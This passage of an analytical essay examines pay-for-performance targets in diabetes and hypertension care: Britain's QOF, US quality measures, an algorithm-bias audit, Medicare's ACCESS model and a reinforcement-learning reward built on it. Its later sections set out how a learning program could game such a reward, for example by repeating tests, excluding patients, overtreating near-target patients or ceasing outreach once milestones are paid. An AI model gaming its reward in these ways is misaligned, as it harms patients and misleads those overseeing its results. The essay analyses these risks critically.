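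The lowest threshold rose to 7.5% in 2011. In *Will changes to QOF affect diabetes care?*, Brown attributes the change to ACCORD and to a study of medical records by Currie and colleagues, in which death rates were lowest at an HbA1c of about 7.5% and higher on either side. Brown adds that many primary care teams would call the change a step backwards.

The records study was the weaker reason, because illness itself can lower HbA1c. *Control of glycemia and blood pressure in British adults with diabetes mellitus* found that, among people taking glucose-lowering drugs, HbA1c was below 6.5% in 26% of the fittest and 33% of those with moderate or severe frailty. Frail people often eat less and lose weight, so some of the deaths at low HbA1c were probably due to frailty and not to treatment, although a frail person whose glucose is falling does need less treatment.

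The blood pressure threshold had critics too. The doctors' magazine Pulse reported Iona Heath's argument that the payments pushed practices to medicate people with mildly raised pressure and no other illness, who would gain nothing. Blood Pressure UK, a charity, supported the 140/90 target and cited a pilot in which the share of patients meeting it rose from 52% to almost 62% in six months. Trials reported since then mostly favour a systolic target below 140 for people at high cardiovascular risk, but they provide little evidence about the low-risk patients Heath described.

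### Effects on control, admissions and deaths

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of what happened when payments began or stopped. Quality was already improving before payments began in 2004, so the review compared each measure with its earlier trend. The table gives the median difference from that trend in percentage points.

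| Measure | One year after payment began | Three years after it began | Three years after it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Biomarker targets, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

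Payment had little lasting effect on biomarkers. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* cites two British studies in which the HbA1c trend may even have worsened. Pulse reports a study of hypertension that found no change in control, prescribing trends or adverse outcomes.

These comparisons assume that the earlier trend would have continued without payment. That is doubtful for measures already close to 100%, so the payments may have achieved more than the table suggests.

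The drop after payments stopped is also hard to interpret, because the framework counts a patient with no reading as one who missed the target. Suppose a practice measures 90% of its patients and 70% of those have controlled blood pressure, which gives a score of 63%. If it then measures only 75% of its patients, the score falls to 52.5% although nobody's blood pressure has changed. Something similar happened during the pandemic. Far fewer patients had a recorded blood pressure, but control changed only modestly, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Covid-19 had a significant impact on blood pressure recording*.

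Ho and colleagues also describe two studies of outcomes. By the third year, emergency admissions for conditions the framework covered had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, though other policies changed in the same period. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than in a matched set of other countries. Because the payments barely lowered biomarkers, the framework provides little evidence about whether lowering them saves lives or otherwise helps patients.

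Payment for some tasks could also draw effort away from others. After three years, measures that never earned money were about 2 percentage points below their earlier trend, and patients reported slightly less continuity of care. However, *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching* (Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández, 2025) found no sign that doctors' effort on one paid task reduced their effort on another, and found that some paid tasks reinforced each other.

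### Readings at the threshold

Health economists studied the effect of the temporary 140/90 target of 2013 by comparing the records of 107,148 people with hypertension. Prescribing of blood pressure drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points, as intended. But doctors also became 8.8 points more likely to take another reading when the first one missed the new target, and they exempted slightly more patients from the count. The share of patients recorded at exactly the target rose by 3.1 points, to 16.6%.

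Much of that 16.6% is ordinary rounding, since 140 and 90 both end in zero and many staff round their readings. Only the increase is evidence of a response to the payment, but it is good evidence. Nothing in the body changes at 140 mmHg, so when more readings cluster at a threshold soon after payment is tied to it, the payment is by far the most likely cause.

Repeating a high reading is good practice, because the first is often inflated by nerves or a rushed walk. But repeating only the readings that miss the target distorts the results. In an invented example, a man's blood pressure readings average 143, with a standard deviation of 8. One reading has a 35% chance of being 140 or below. If the nurse takes up to three and stops at the first that meets the target, the chance rises to 73%, even though his treatment hasn't changed.

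Careless measurement can hide high blood pressure that automatic monitors detect. Kottke, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program*, studied American clinics that replaced manual cuffs with automatic monitors. Staff recorded fewer rounded numbers, and the average systolic reading rose immediately. In *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China*, automated readings were 12.3 mmHg higher, and the share of patients with controlled hypertension fell from 90.2% to 42.0%. Neither study isolates the effect of target payments.

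### Patients left out of the count

A practice can remove a patient from a target if the treatment is unsuitable, or if the patient is already on the highest tolerable dose, declines, or ignores two invitations. NHS England requires practices to decide separately for each patient and record the reason.

This rule protects patients, because without it a practice would lose income for not lowering a dying woman's glucose. Sun and colleagues' reward has no such exception for patients whose HbA1c no safe drug could bring below 7%.

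The rule also gives practices an easier way to earn points, by excluding patients who miss the target. If 60 of a practice's 100 patients meet the HbA1c target and it excludes ten of the other 40, its rate rises from 60% to 66.7% (60 out of 90) and its points rise from 10.6 to 13.5. To earn as many points by treatment, it would have to get nearly seven more patients to 7.5% or below.

Pape, Huckvale and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management*, studied a local scheme that paid extra for more ambitious targets. Practices' scores rose significantly, but because they excluded more patients. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether those exclusions were wrong. Fewer patients can safely reach a harder target, so a careful doctor would make some of the extra exclusions.

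### American measures and overtreatment

In 2006 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which grades US health plans, introduced a measure of how many people with diabetes had an HbA1c below 7%. After the ACCORD trial, it limited that measure to people under 65 without heart disease or certain other serious conditions, and added a looser measure with a threshold of 8%. It eventually dropped the 7% measure.

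Many older Americans were by then on more treatment than they needed. Tseng and colleagues (2014) examined 205,857 Veterans Affairs patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea and were at high risk of hypoglycaemia because they were 75 or over, had poor kidney function or had dementia. In 2009 half of them had an HbA1c below 7%, and 11% were below 6%. Under the original measure, patients aged 18 to 75 with an HbA1c below 7% would have counted as well controlled.

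Doctors were also slow to reduce treatment. Sussman and colleagues (2015) found that among veterans over 70 with diabetes, doctors cut back glucose drugs for only 27% of those with an HbA1c below 6%. They cut back blood pressure drugs for 19% of patients with very low blood pressure, hardly more than the 15% among patients whose pressure wasn't low. A measure that gives credit for staying below a threshold gives doctors no reason to stop a drug, and stopping one risks losing the credit.

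Still, neither study compared doctors who worked under a target with doctors who didn't. Habit, older guidelines or fear of being blamed for a complication could have produced the same figures.

### Hospital admissions for low glucose

Lipska and colleagues (2014) counted hospital admissions among Medicare patients aged 65 or over. In 1999 there were 114 admissions for high glucose and 94 for low glucose per 100,000 people. By 2011 admissions for high glucose had fallen to 70, while those for low glucose had risen to 105. Readers often cite this reversal as proof of overtreatment.

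However, diabetes became more common over those years. After adjustment for that, admissions for hypoglycaemia fell by about 10% and those for hyperglycaemia by 55%. Hypoglycaemia therefore overtook hyperglycaemia as a cause of admission mainly because admissions for hyperglycaemia fell so much. That is partly a success of treatment, although hypoglycaemia, which treatment usually causes, hardly improved.

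Later figures on hospital care for low glucose are mixed. Wang, Geiss and colleagues (2015) found in *Trends in Emergency Department Visit Rates for Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemic Crisis* that emergency visits for low glucose fell from 1.8 to 1.4 per 100 adults with diabetes between 2006 and 2011. Rates were highest among those aged 75 and over. *Medication-Related Hospital Admissions and Emergency Department Visits in Older People with Diabetes* describes a study of American hospital records in which the share of patients with an emergency visit or admission for low glucose rose from 0.12% to 0.31% between 2006 and 2015. *National Trends and Predictors of Adverse Outcomes in Hypoglycemia Hospitalizations* estimates that there were 330,910 American admissions from 2017 to 2022, or about 55,000 a year. Medicare covered 70% of them, and 1.6% of the patients died in hospital.

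Among older people with type 2 diabetes in Britain, hospital admissions for hypoglycaemia rose by about 9% a year from 1998 to 2009, then fell by about 8% a year until 2013. The rise began six years before the payment framework, and the fall began in the year the HbA1c target tightened to 7%, so the target can't explain the overall trend, though it may still have harmed some people.

### Evidence that payment helps

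The best evidence for target payments comes from a randomised trial in which Petersen and colleagues (2013) assigned Veterans Affairs clinics to different kinds of bonus for hypertension care. The main measure was the share of patients whose blood pressure was controlled or whose doctor responded appropriately when it wasn't. That share rose by about 8 percentage points more in clinics where individual doctors received the bonus than in clinics without one, and low blood pressure did not become significantly more common. The gain faded after the payments ended.

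In Taiwan, doctors who join a diabetes payment scheme have had lasting success in controlling their patients' HbA1c. *The Linkages Between Reimbursement and Prevention* cites a study in which these patients were also less likely to die. It cites another in which paying only for tests and visits had no effect, but quality of care improved once the scheme also rewarded results. However, doctors choose whether to join and which patients to enrol, so some of the difference in deaths could be because the enrolled patients were healthier to begin with.

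*From Volume to Value*, a 2026 review of payment schemes, concludes that incentives change staff behaviour more reliably than they change patient outcomes. Most of the studies it covers lasted two years or less, too short for much of the benefit of lower HbA1c to appear.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Researchers have also used biomarkers to expose a worse proxy for patients' needs, their predicted medical costs. American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, and does not use reinforcement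 learning. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

The software predicted cost well for both Black and White patients without using race as an input. To test whether it also predicted need, the researchers used medical records to compare the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

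Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. A score that accurately predicted spending therefore ranked them as healthier than they were.

The HbA1c gap is the least certain part of this evidence. Black Americans tend to have a higher HbA1c than White Americans with the same average glucose, by about 0.4 points in one 2017 study of type 1 diabetes, so a large part of the 0.6-point gap may not reflect worse diabetes. But blood pressure and the illness counts also suggest that the Black patients were in worse health. The illness counts may understate that difference, since people who make fewer doctor visits have fewer recorded diagnoses.

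The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically enrolled group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, meaning the quantity the model learns to predict.

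| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

One of the three labels selects nearly twice as many Black patients as another. All three look reasonable, though, and a designer who checked only overall accuracy could have chosen any of them.

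The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the score to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test somewhat favors the new score, because it judges the score by illness, which the score is now partly designed to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether the newly selected patients became healthier, and the patients with the most illnesses may not be the ones who benefit most from extra nursing.

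HbA1c and blood pressure were useful in this audit because they indicate fairly well who is ill, and nobody was trying to improve the score by changing them. For them to work as rewards, lowering them must also make people healthier.

### Doctors and learning programs

A doctor on a target payment has other reasons to act well, including professional pride, fear of being sued and patients' complaints of feeling faint. Most of a practice's income also comes from other sources. A learning program has only its reward and any limits its designers set. It might therefore pursue a flawed target further than British practices did, and unless its designers add a ceiling like the framework's 75%, its reward rises with every extra patient below the threshold.

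Doctors can improve their results against a target by repeating a reading, rounding it down or excluding the patient. A program that only chooses drugs can do none of these, but one that can also schedule tests or mark patients as unsuitable could learn to improve its score by repeating tests or excluding patients.

A program also repeats the same error wherever anyone installs it, whereas thousands of practices respond to a payment in different ways. A doctor can ignore a payment target for one frail patient without waiting for the rule to change. Human review may not correct much of a program's error. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where doctors had the final say on enrolment, 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them 26.9%.

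A program trained on British records would also learn from the way doctors responded to target payments. If a nurse writes 140 for a man whose pressure is 143, a threshold reward credits the drug he was taking. If the practices that round down the most also prescribe one drug more than others do, the program would learn to recommend that drug, even if it lowers blood pressure no better than the alternatives.

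## Medicare's ACCESS payments and a reward modelled on them

On 5 July 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people, began a ten-year test of paying for chronic care by results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the programme ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It pays organisations that manage patients with technology such as apps, connected devices and video visits, and lets them choose how to reach its targets. Two months before the test began, Singh and colleagues published a reward for reinforcement learning based on those targets, so weaknesses in the payment scheme could carry over to a program trained on that reward.

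### The targets and the payment

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rules for ACCESS through 2027. One track covers diabetes, kidney disease and diseased arteries, another covers high blood pressure and other early risks, and two more cover chronic pain and mental health. A patient with diabetes can meet each measure in either of two ways.

| Measure | Control at the end of the year | Improvement since the start |
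|---|---|---|
| SBP | Below 130 mmHg | Down 15 mmHg |
| HbA1c | Below 7.5% | Down 1 percentage point |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30, and no more than 5% gained | Down 5% |
| LDL cholesterol, for patients with abnormal blood fats or diseased arteries | Below 100 mg/dL, or below 70 with diseased arteries | Down 30 mg/dL |

The hypothetical 72-year-old woman starts with an SBP of 148 mmHg and an HbA1c of 8.1%, so she needs an SBP of 133 mmHg or lower and an HbA1c below 7.5%. A man whose HbA1c starts at 11% succeeds if it falls to 10%, an improvement that would earn no credit under Sun and colleagues' threshold.

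A patient counts as a success only if they meet every measure that applies to them. If a typical patient has four measures and the results are independent, the chance of meeting each one must be about 84% for half the patients to succeed. Progress on three measures earns nothing if the patient can't meet the fourth, so a company has little financial reason to work on the blood pressure of someone who can't lose the required weight.

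For each patient in the diabetes track, the company can receive up to $420 in the first year and $210 in later years. Medicare pays 80% of this and the patient owes the rest, which the company may waive. Medicare pays for drugs and laboratory tests separately, so the company doesn't bear the cost of an expensive drug it prescribes to reach a target.

CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the year is over. The company receives all of it if at least 50% of its patients succeed. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives the formula for companies that fall short:

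share of full payment = share of patients who succeed / 50%

The share never drops below half, although CMS can expel companies that do badly.

### Which patients are worth extra effort

Suppose a company has ten patients in their first year in the diabetes track. Medicare's share of the full payment is $336 per patient, or $3,360 in total.

| Patients who succeed | Share of full payment | Medicare pays | Gain from the last success |
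|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% | $1,680 | $0 |
| 3 | 60% | $2,016 | $336 |
| 4 | 80% | $2,688 | $672 |
| 5 | 100% | $3,360 | $672 |
| 6 to 10 | 100% | $3,360 | $0 |

Near the end of the year, four patients have succeeded. One of the other six, a man, has met every target except blood pressure, which has fallen from 140 to 131 mmHg. Another, a woman, has lowered her HbA1c from 10.4% to 10.0% and needs to reach 9.4%. A company that cared only about payment would spend up to $672 on lowering the man's blood pressure by another 2 mmHg, because that is the easiest way to get a fifth success. Based on associations in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, that reduction would correspond to about 3% fewer microvascular complications for him, and the 0.6-point reduction she still needs would correspond to about 24% fewer for her. Once he succeeds, the company earns nothing more that year from helping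 her or the other four.

In practice the company doesn't know in advance which patients will succeed, so it has some reason to treat more than five. If all ten have a 50% chance, raising one patient's chance by ten percentage points is worth about $30 to the company, compared with about $1.30 if they all have an 80% chance. A company with thousands of patients can predict its success rate more accurately, so its financial incentive disappears more abruptly once that rate is comfortably above 50%.

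A learning program that used the company's income as its reward would have the same incentives. Few people who run a clinic would deliberately neglect the sixth patient, and a company that did so would look worse in the results CMS plans to publish. In its application document, CMS also says it will raise the 50% threshold in later years, which would give companies a financial reason to treat more patients but would not remove the cut-off.

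### Early reports and new baselines

A company can submit a patient's final readings up to 90 days before the end of the year in the diabetes and early-risk tracks, and up to 180 days before in the pain and mental health tracks. If those readings meet the targets, the patient counts as a success even if their condition later worsens. The company must keep providing care and sending quarterly readings to collect the remaining monthly payments, but the later readings don't change the result.

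Each year of care starts from a new baseline, which can reward a relapse. The table shows two patients' systolic pressure over two years.

| | Steady patient | Relapsing patient |
|---|---|---|
| Start of first year | 160 | 160 |
| End of first year | 145, success | 145, success |
| Start of second year | 145 | 160 |
| End of second year | 140, failure | 145, success |

The steady patient has lower blood pressure for most of the second year but counts as a failure, because a fall from 145 to 140 mmHg is too small and 140 is still above the control target. The relapsing patient earns credit for the same 15 mmHg twice. This resembles the loop in Zheng and colleagues' reward, though here it takes two years and the second year pays half as much. CMS would see the relapse in the readings it collects for monitoring.

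Companies could also exploit the age limits on readings. A blood pressure reading must be no more than 15 days old when the company submits it, but an HbA1c result from someone with diabetes can be up to a year old. Read literally, the rule would let a company use an old, high result as the baseline. If a doctor had brought a patient's HbA1c from 9.4% to 8.3% before she enrolled, a company that submitted the 9.4% would already have the one-point improvement it needed. The same rule could let a company use a good result from the fourth month at the end of the year.

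### Harms that don't affect the payment

Payment in the diabetes and early-risk tracks does not depend on any measure of hypoglycaemia, falls, low blood pressure or how patients feel. Companies must submit kidney tests at the start for patients with diabetes or kidney disease, but the results don't have to meet a target. If the hypothetical woman fell during an episode of hypoglycaemia and broke her wrist, the company could still count her as a success, and Medicare would pay separately to treat the fracture.

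CMS does ask patients about their health in the other two tracks. People treated for pain report how much it interferes with their lives, and people treated for depression or anxiety complete symptom questionnaires. Both groups also answer a single question about whether they have got better or worse since treatment began. Submitting an answer counts towards payment whatever the answer is, but the question shows that CMS can collect such information cheaply. CMS could add the same question to the diabetes and blood pressure tracks.

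The weight target provides some indirect protection. A patient with a body mass index of 32 must lose weight to succeed, which makes sulfonylureas and insulin less attractive than a GLP-1 drug, even though all of them lower HbA1c. The target doesn't protect thin patients in this way. A 79-year-old with a body mass index of 21 who loses weight because she is eating too little still meets the weight target, which has no lower limit, like the targets for HbA1c and blood pressure.

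Under a separate rule, CMS reduces a company's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services with another provider for the same condition, because Medicare would be paying twice. Those services include continuous glucose monitoring, so the rule may slightly discourage a test that would reveal hypoglycaemia.

### Protections

CMS has closed some of the loopholes that British practices could use under their payment framework. Patients who drop out or lose contact still count as failures, so a company can't raise its success rate by losing them. Blood pressure readings must come from an approved upper-arm cuff that transmits them, and each submission must average at least three. Nobody can type in a number, which makes it much harder to record 143 as 140. CMS can also demand the cuff's logs and recover money if a company can't support its figures. A company could still take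 several sets of readings in the 15 days before a report and submit the best, though the logs might reveal this.

Measuring improvement from each patient's own baseline reduces the incentive to turn away people who are far from control. Some patients are still more attractive than others, since someone who starts at 131 mmHg needs to drop only 2 mmHg, while someone who starts at 160 needs to drop 15. Companies can advertise directly to patients, so they can to some extent seek out those whose targets are easier to meet.

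CMS excludes people who have moderate or severe dementia, are in hospice care, enter long-term nursing home care, or are frail and aged 81 or over. A frail woman of 78 who lives at home has the same HbA1c target, 7.5%, as a healthy woman of 66. That is stricter than the 8% Alosa Health advises for older people with several chronic illnesses, although someone who starts above 8.5% can succeed without reaching 7.5%.

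The main protection against overtreatment is monitoring by CMS, which says it will look for signs of "excessive treatment intensity" in insurance claims and clinical data and can remove companies that persistently overtreat. Claims will show a hospital admission for low glucose, but not an episode that a patient treats at home with orange juice. Every company must also have a doctor as medical director and a written plan for adverse events. Publishing each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, gives companies a reason to aim above the 50% threshold, but those results come from the same measures as the payment.

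The strongest safeguard is the evaluation. In the first year CMS randomly assigns one in ten eligible applicants to a control group that receives ordinary Medicare care for 12 months. Medicare has claims for both groups, so evaluators can compare hospital admissions for falls, hypoglycaemia and strokes without relying on the company's reports. Harms can appear within a year, but most of the benefit takes longer, so a disappointing first comparison would not prove that the targets are wrong.

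### A reward that pays once per milestone

Singh and colleagues want a program to bring patients under control as quickly as possible. Their reward is

r = w₁ × first improvement + w₂ × larger improvement + w₃ × control − cost of the action

Each milestone equals 1 at the first reading that reaches it and 0 at every other reading, so it pays once. (The published equation prints the same weight three times, but the text makes clear that there are three.) The simulation used these values:

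| Milestone | Hypertension | Type 2 diabetes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | SBP down 15 mmHg | HbA1c down 1 point | 1.0 |
| Larger improvement | SBP down 25 mmHg | HbA1c down 1.5 points | 1.5 |
| Control | Below 130 mmHg for four weeks | Below 7.0% for four weeks | 2.5 |

Each drug change lowers the reward by 0.01 points, and each contact with the patient lowers it by 0.005. The discount factor is 0.97 per week, so a milestone reached after 23 weeks is worth about half as much as one reached immediately.

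The reward does not account for a patient's health after she has passed all three milestones. If her blood pressure climbs back to 150, the program loses no points. It still loses 0.005 points for contacting her to keep her taking her tablets, so it scores highest if it stops contacting her. Singh and colleagues suggest adding rewards or penalties for later events such as loss of control, but did not include any in this simulation.

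Adding the milestones together also encourages overtreatment in patients who start close to the target. About one in ten of the simulated patients with diabetes would have an HbA1c of 7.5% or less without treatment. A man with an HbA1c of 7.4% earns the program 2.5 points by staying at 6.9% for four weeks. Lowering his HbA1c to 6.4% earns another point, and lowering it to 5.9% earns another 1.5, though 5.9% is below even the 6.0% that ACCORD's intensive group aimed for. ACCESS doesn't have this problem, because a patient needs only control or improvement and the company is paid nothing extra for achieving both.

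### What happened in the simulation

Singh and colleagues expected frequent rewards to help. They estimate that the milestones would produce around one reward per patient per year, against 0.2 from rewarding only control and 0.01 from rewarding only survival. They compared the milestone reward with one given at the end of the simulated period, which adds 2.5 points if the patient is under control then and subtracts 2.5 for a poor outcome.

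The programs learned from the records of simulated clinicians. Half the patients had clinicians who were slow to increase treatment, 30% had quicker ones, and 20% had quick ones who also contacted patients often. Some versions gave more weight to records from clinicians whose patients had better readings. With the published settings, a record from the best group counted about 245 times as much as one from the worst.

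| Policy | Diabetes: first improvement | Diabetes: control | Hypertension: control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 91% | 27% | 14% |
| Milestone reward, all clinicians equal | 72% | 16% | 14% |
| Milestone reward, better clinicians weighted | 74% | 17% | 12% |
| End-of-period reward, better clinicians weighted | 92% | 42% | 18% |

In diabetes, the program trained on the reward modelled on ACCESS did worse than the clinicians it learned from. Singh and colleagues say the reward gave too much credit for partial improvement, which weakened the incentive to reach control. They blame their simple method, which sorts patients into a few hundred states, and expect a richer one to do better.

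Their explanation doesn't fit all the results. If the program had learned to stop at partial improvement, it should at least have achieved that often, but only 74% of its patients reached the first milestone, compared with 91% of the clinicians' patients. The reward also favoured going further, since the points for reaching control equalled the penalty for 250 drug changes. More likely, the program failed to find the policy that scored best on its own reward. The state seems to record how far a patient's reading has fallen but not which milestones have already been rewarded. The same improvement would then earn a point in one record and nothing in another, with nothing in the state to account for the difference.

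Singh and colleagues also conclude that weighting the clinicians mattered more than the choice of reward. Their table suggests the opposite for diabetes, where weighting raised control from 16% to 17% and changing the reward raised it from 17% to 42%. They report no result for the end-of-period reward without weighting, so the weighting's contribution to the 42% is unknown.

The appendix describes no side effects. A simulated patient can't have a hypoglycaemic episode, faint, fall or die, and lower readings never do harm. Stronger treatment lowers SBP by about 20 mmHg on average instead of 10, and its only drawback is the 0.01-point penalty for changing the drug. A program that gives nearly everyone the strongest treatment is therefore close to ideal in this simulator, so the 42% doesn't show whether real patients would be better off.

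The simulator probably also exaggerates the value of contacting patients. A typical patient takes the tablets in 70% of weeks, or 98% with outreach. In the published formula, one missed week returns the reading to its untreated level, which is wrong for HbA1c because it reflects about three months. A typical patient therefore has a 24% chance of going four weeks without such a jump, or 92% with outreach. This may explain some of the best program's lead.

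With real records, weighting clinicians by their patients' readings would also underrate doctors who specialise in frail patients. A doctor who rightly leaves many of these patients at an HbA1c of 8% would look less capable than a colleague who treats everyone to below 7%, and the program would learn mostly from the colleague.

### Can a contract validate a reward?

Singh and colleagues argue that most rewards in medical reinforcement learning are analysts' proposals that nobody has properly checked, whereas theirs "inherits its validity from CMS itself". The argument has some force because CMS consulted experts, published its targets and will hold every participating company to them, so critics can examine them in a way they can't examine weights hidden in one team's code. The blood pressure target also has good support from randomised trials.

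The simulated reward differs from the contract in several ways. It uses an HbA1c limit of 7.0% instead of CMS's 7.5% and adds a middle milestone. CMS pays for either control or improvement, while the reward counts both. A company earns the same amount whether a patient reaches the target in March or December, but the simulated program gets a higher total reward if the patient reaches it in March. Singh and colleagues write that their weights are "not analyst-chosen", but they chose the values of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 themselves. They acknowledge that the contract would suggest roughly equal weights and say they preferred unequal ones for a simulation without payments.

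Even if a reward copied the ACCESS payment rules exactly, the match would show only that CMS is willing to pay for these results. CMS is running a randomised evaluation because it doesn't yet know whether paying for them improves care. It can also change its targets without any new fact about patients. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, last modified in December 2025, gave a 10 mmHg fall in blood pressure as an example of sufficient improvement, but the rules now in force require 15 mmHg. If a payer's approval were enough to make a reward valid, it would have been right to score a fall of 12 mmHg as a success under the earlier document and as a failure under the current rules. British payers also put a 7% HbA1c target in a contract, and they abandoned it two years later.

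A reward that copies only the targets also omits the audits, the exclusions and the monitoring for overtreatment. Singh and colleagues propose their own safeguards, including looser HbA1c targets for frail patients and a supervisory layer, which they did not test, that would send risky or unusual decisions to a clinician. For standard increases in medication, the system would go ahead if the clinician didn't reply within a set time.

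The paper's evidence from outside the simulation is financial. An actuarial firm estimated that about 60% of the value of a chronic care platform comes from shortening the time patients' conditions are uncontrolled. This supports the paper's claim that the reward matches what companies earn money from, but it doesn't show whether the reward matches what patients need.

### The programme in late 2026

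According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, written before the launch, CMS chose 150 participants for the first group. They include the AI doctor start-up Doctronic, the device makers Withings and Whoop, and Aledade, which supports groups of primary care practices. Two of the largest digital health companies, Omada Health and Hinge Health, stayed out. Omada's president said the payments would not cover the cost of good care.

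Some participants welcomed the low rates because they force companies to rely on software. At $35 a month or less per patient, a company can't afford much of a nurse's time. Ashul Govil, medical director of the participant Story Health, agreed that the programme needs heavy use of AI to succeed, but said most of the 150 companies had never really delivered care or shown results for patients. Patrick Sheehan of Withings worried that care could become fragmented if companies recruit patients directly. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues more broadly that CMS's new payment schemes add financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems to manage it.

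In a linked pilot called TEMPO, the FDA can let ACCESS companies use certain digital devices that it has not yet authorised for that use. Manufacturers must agree a plan to limit risks and collect data, and patients must give additional consent.

In September, CMS announced that ACCESS would cover more conditions in 2027, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorder and giving up smoking (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Private insurers whose plans cover 165 million people had agreed in February to align their payments with the ACCESS approach. By late November, Medicare was writing to patients to explain the programme, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026), a notice for pharmacists.

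In November CMS also published an eight-page roadmap on paying for clinical AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that CMS proposes paying for AI that manages chronic disease based on outcomes, with ACCESS as one way to do it, and that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. It acknowledges errors and bias in AI systems but argues that regulators should weigh them against the delays and mistakes of existing care.

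The roadmap's standard for safety and effectiveness is "better than today", which depends on what CMS measures. If CMS used only the diabetes measures that ACCESS pays for, a program that lowered HbA1c more than doctors do would pass even if it caused more hypoglycaemia. The randomised evaluation could detect the extra hypoglycaemia if CMS waits for the results. The first patients enrolled in July 2026, so no company can submit a final result before January 2027 for pain or mental health, or before April 2027 for diabetes or blood pressure. CMS therefore announced the expansion before it had any final results.
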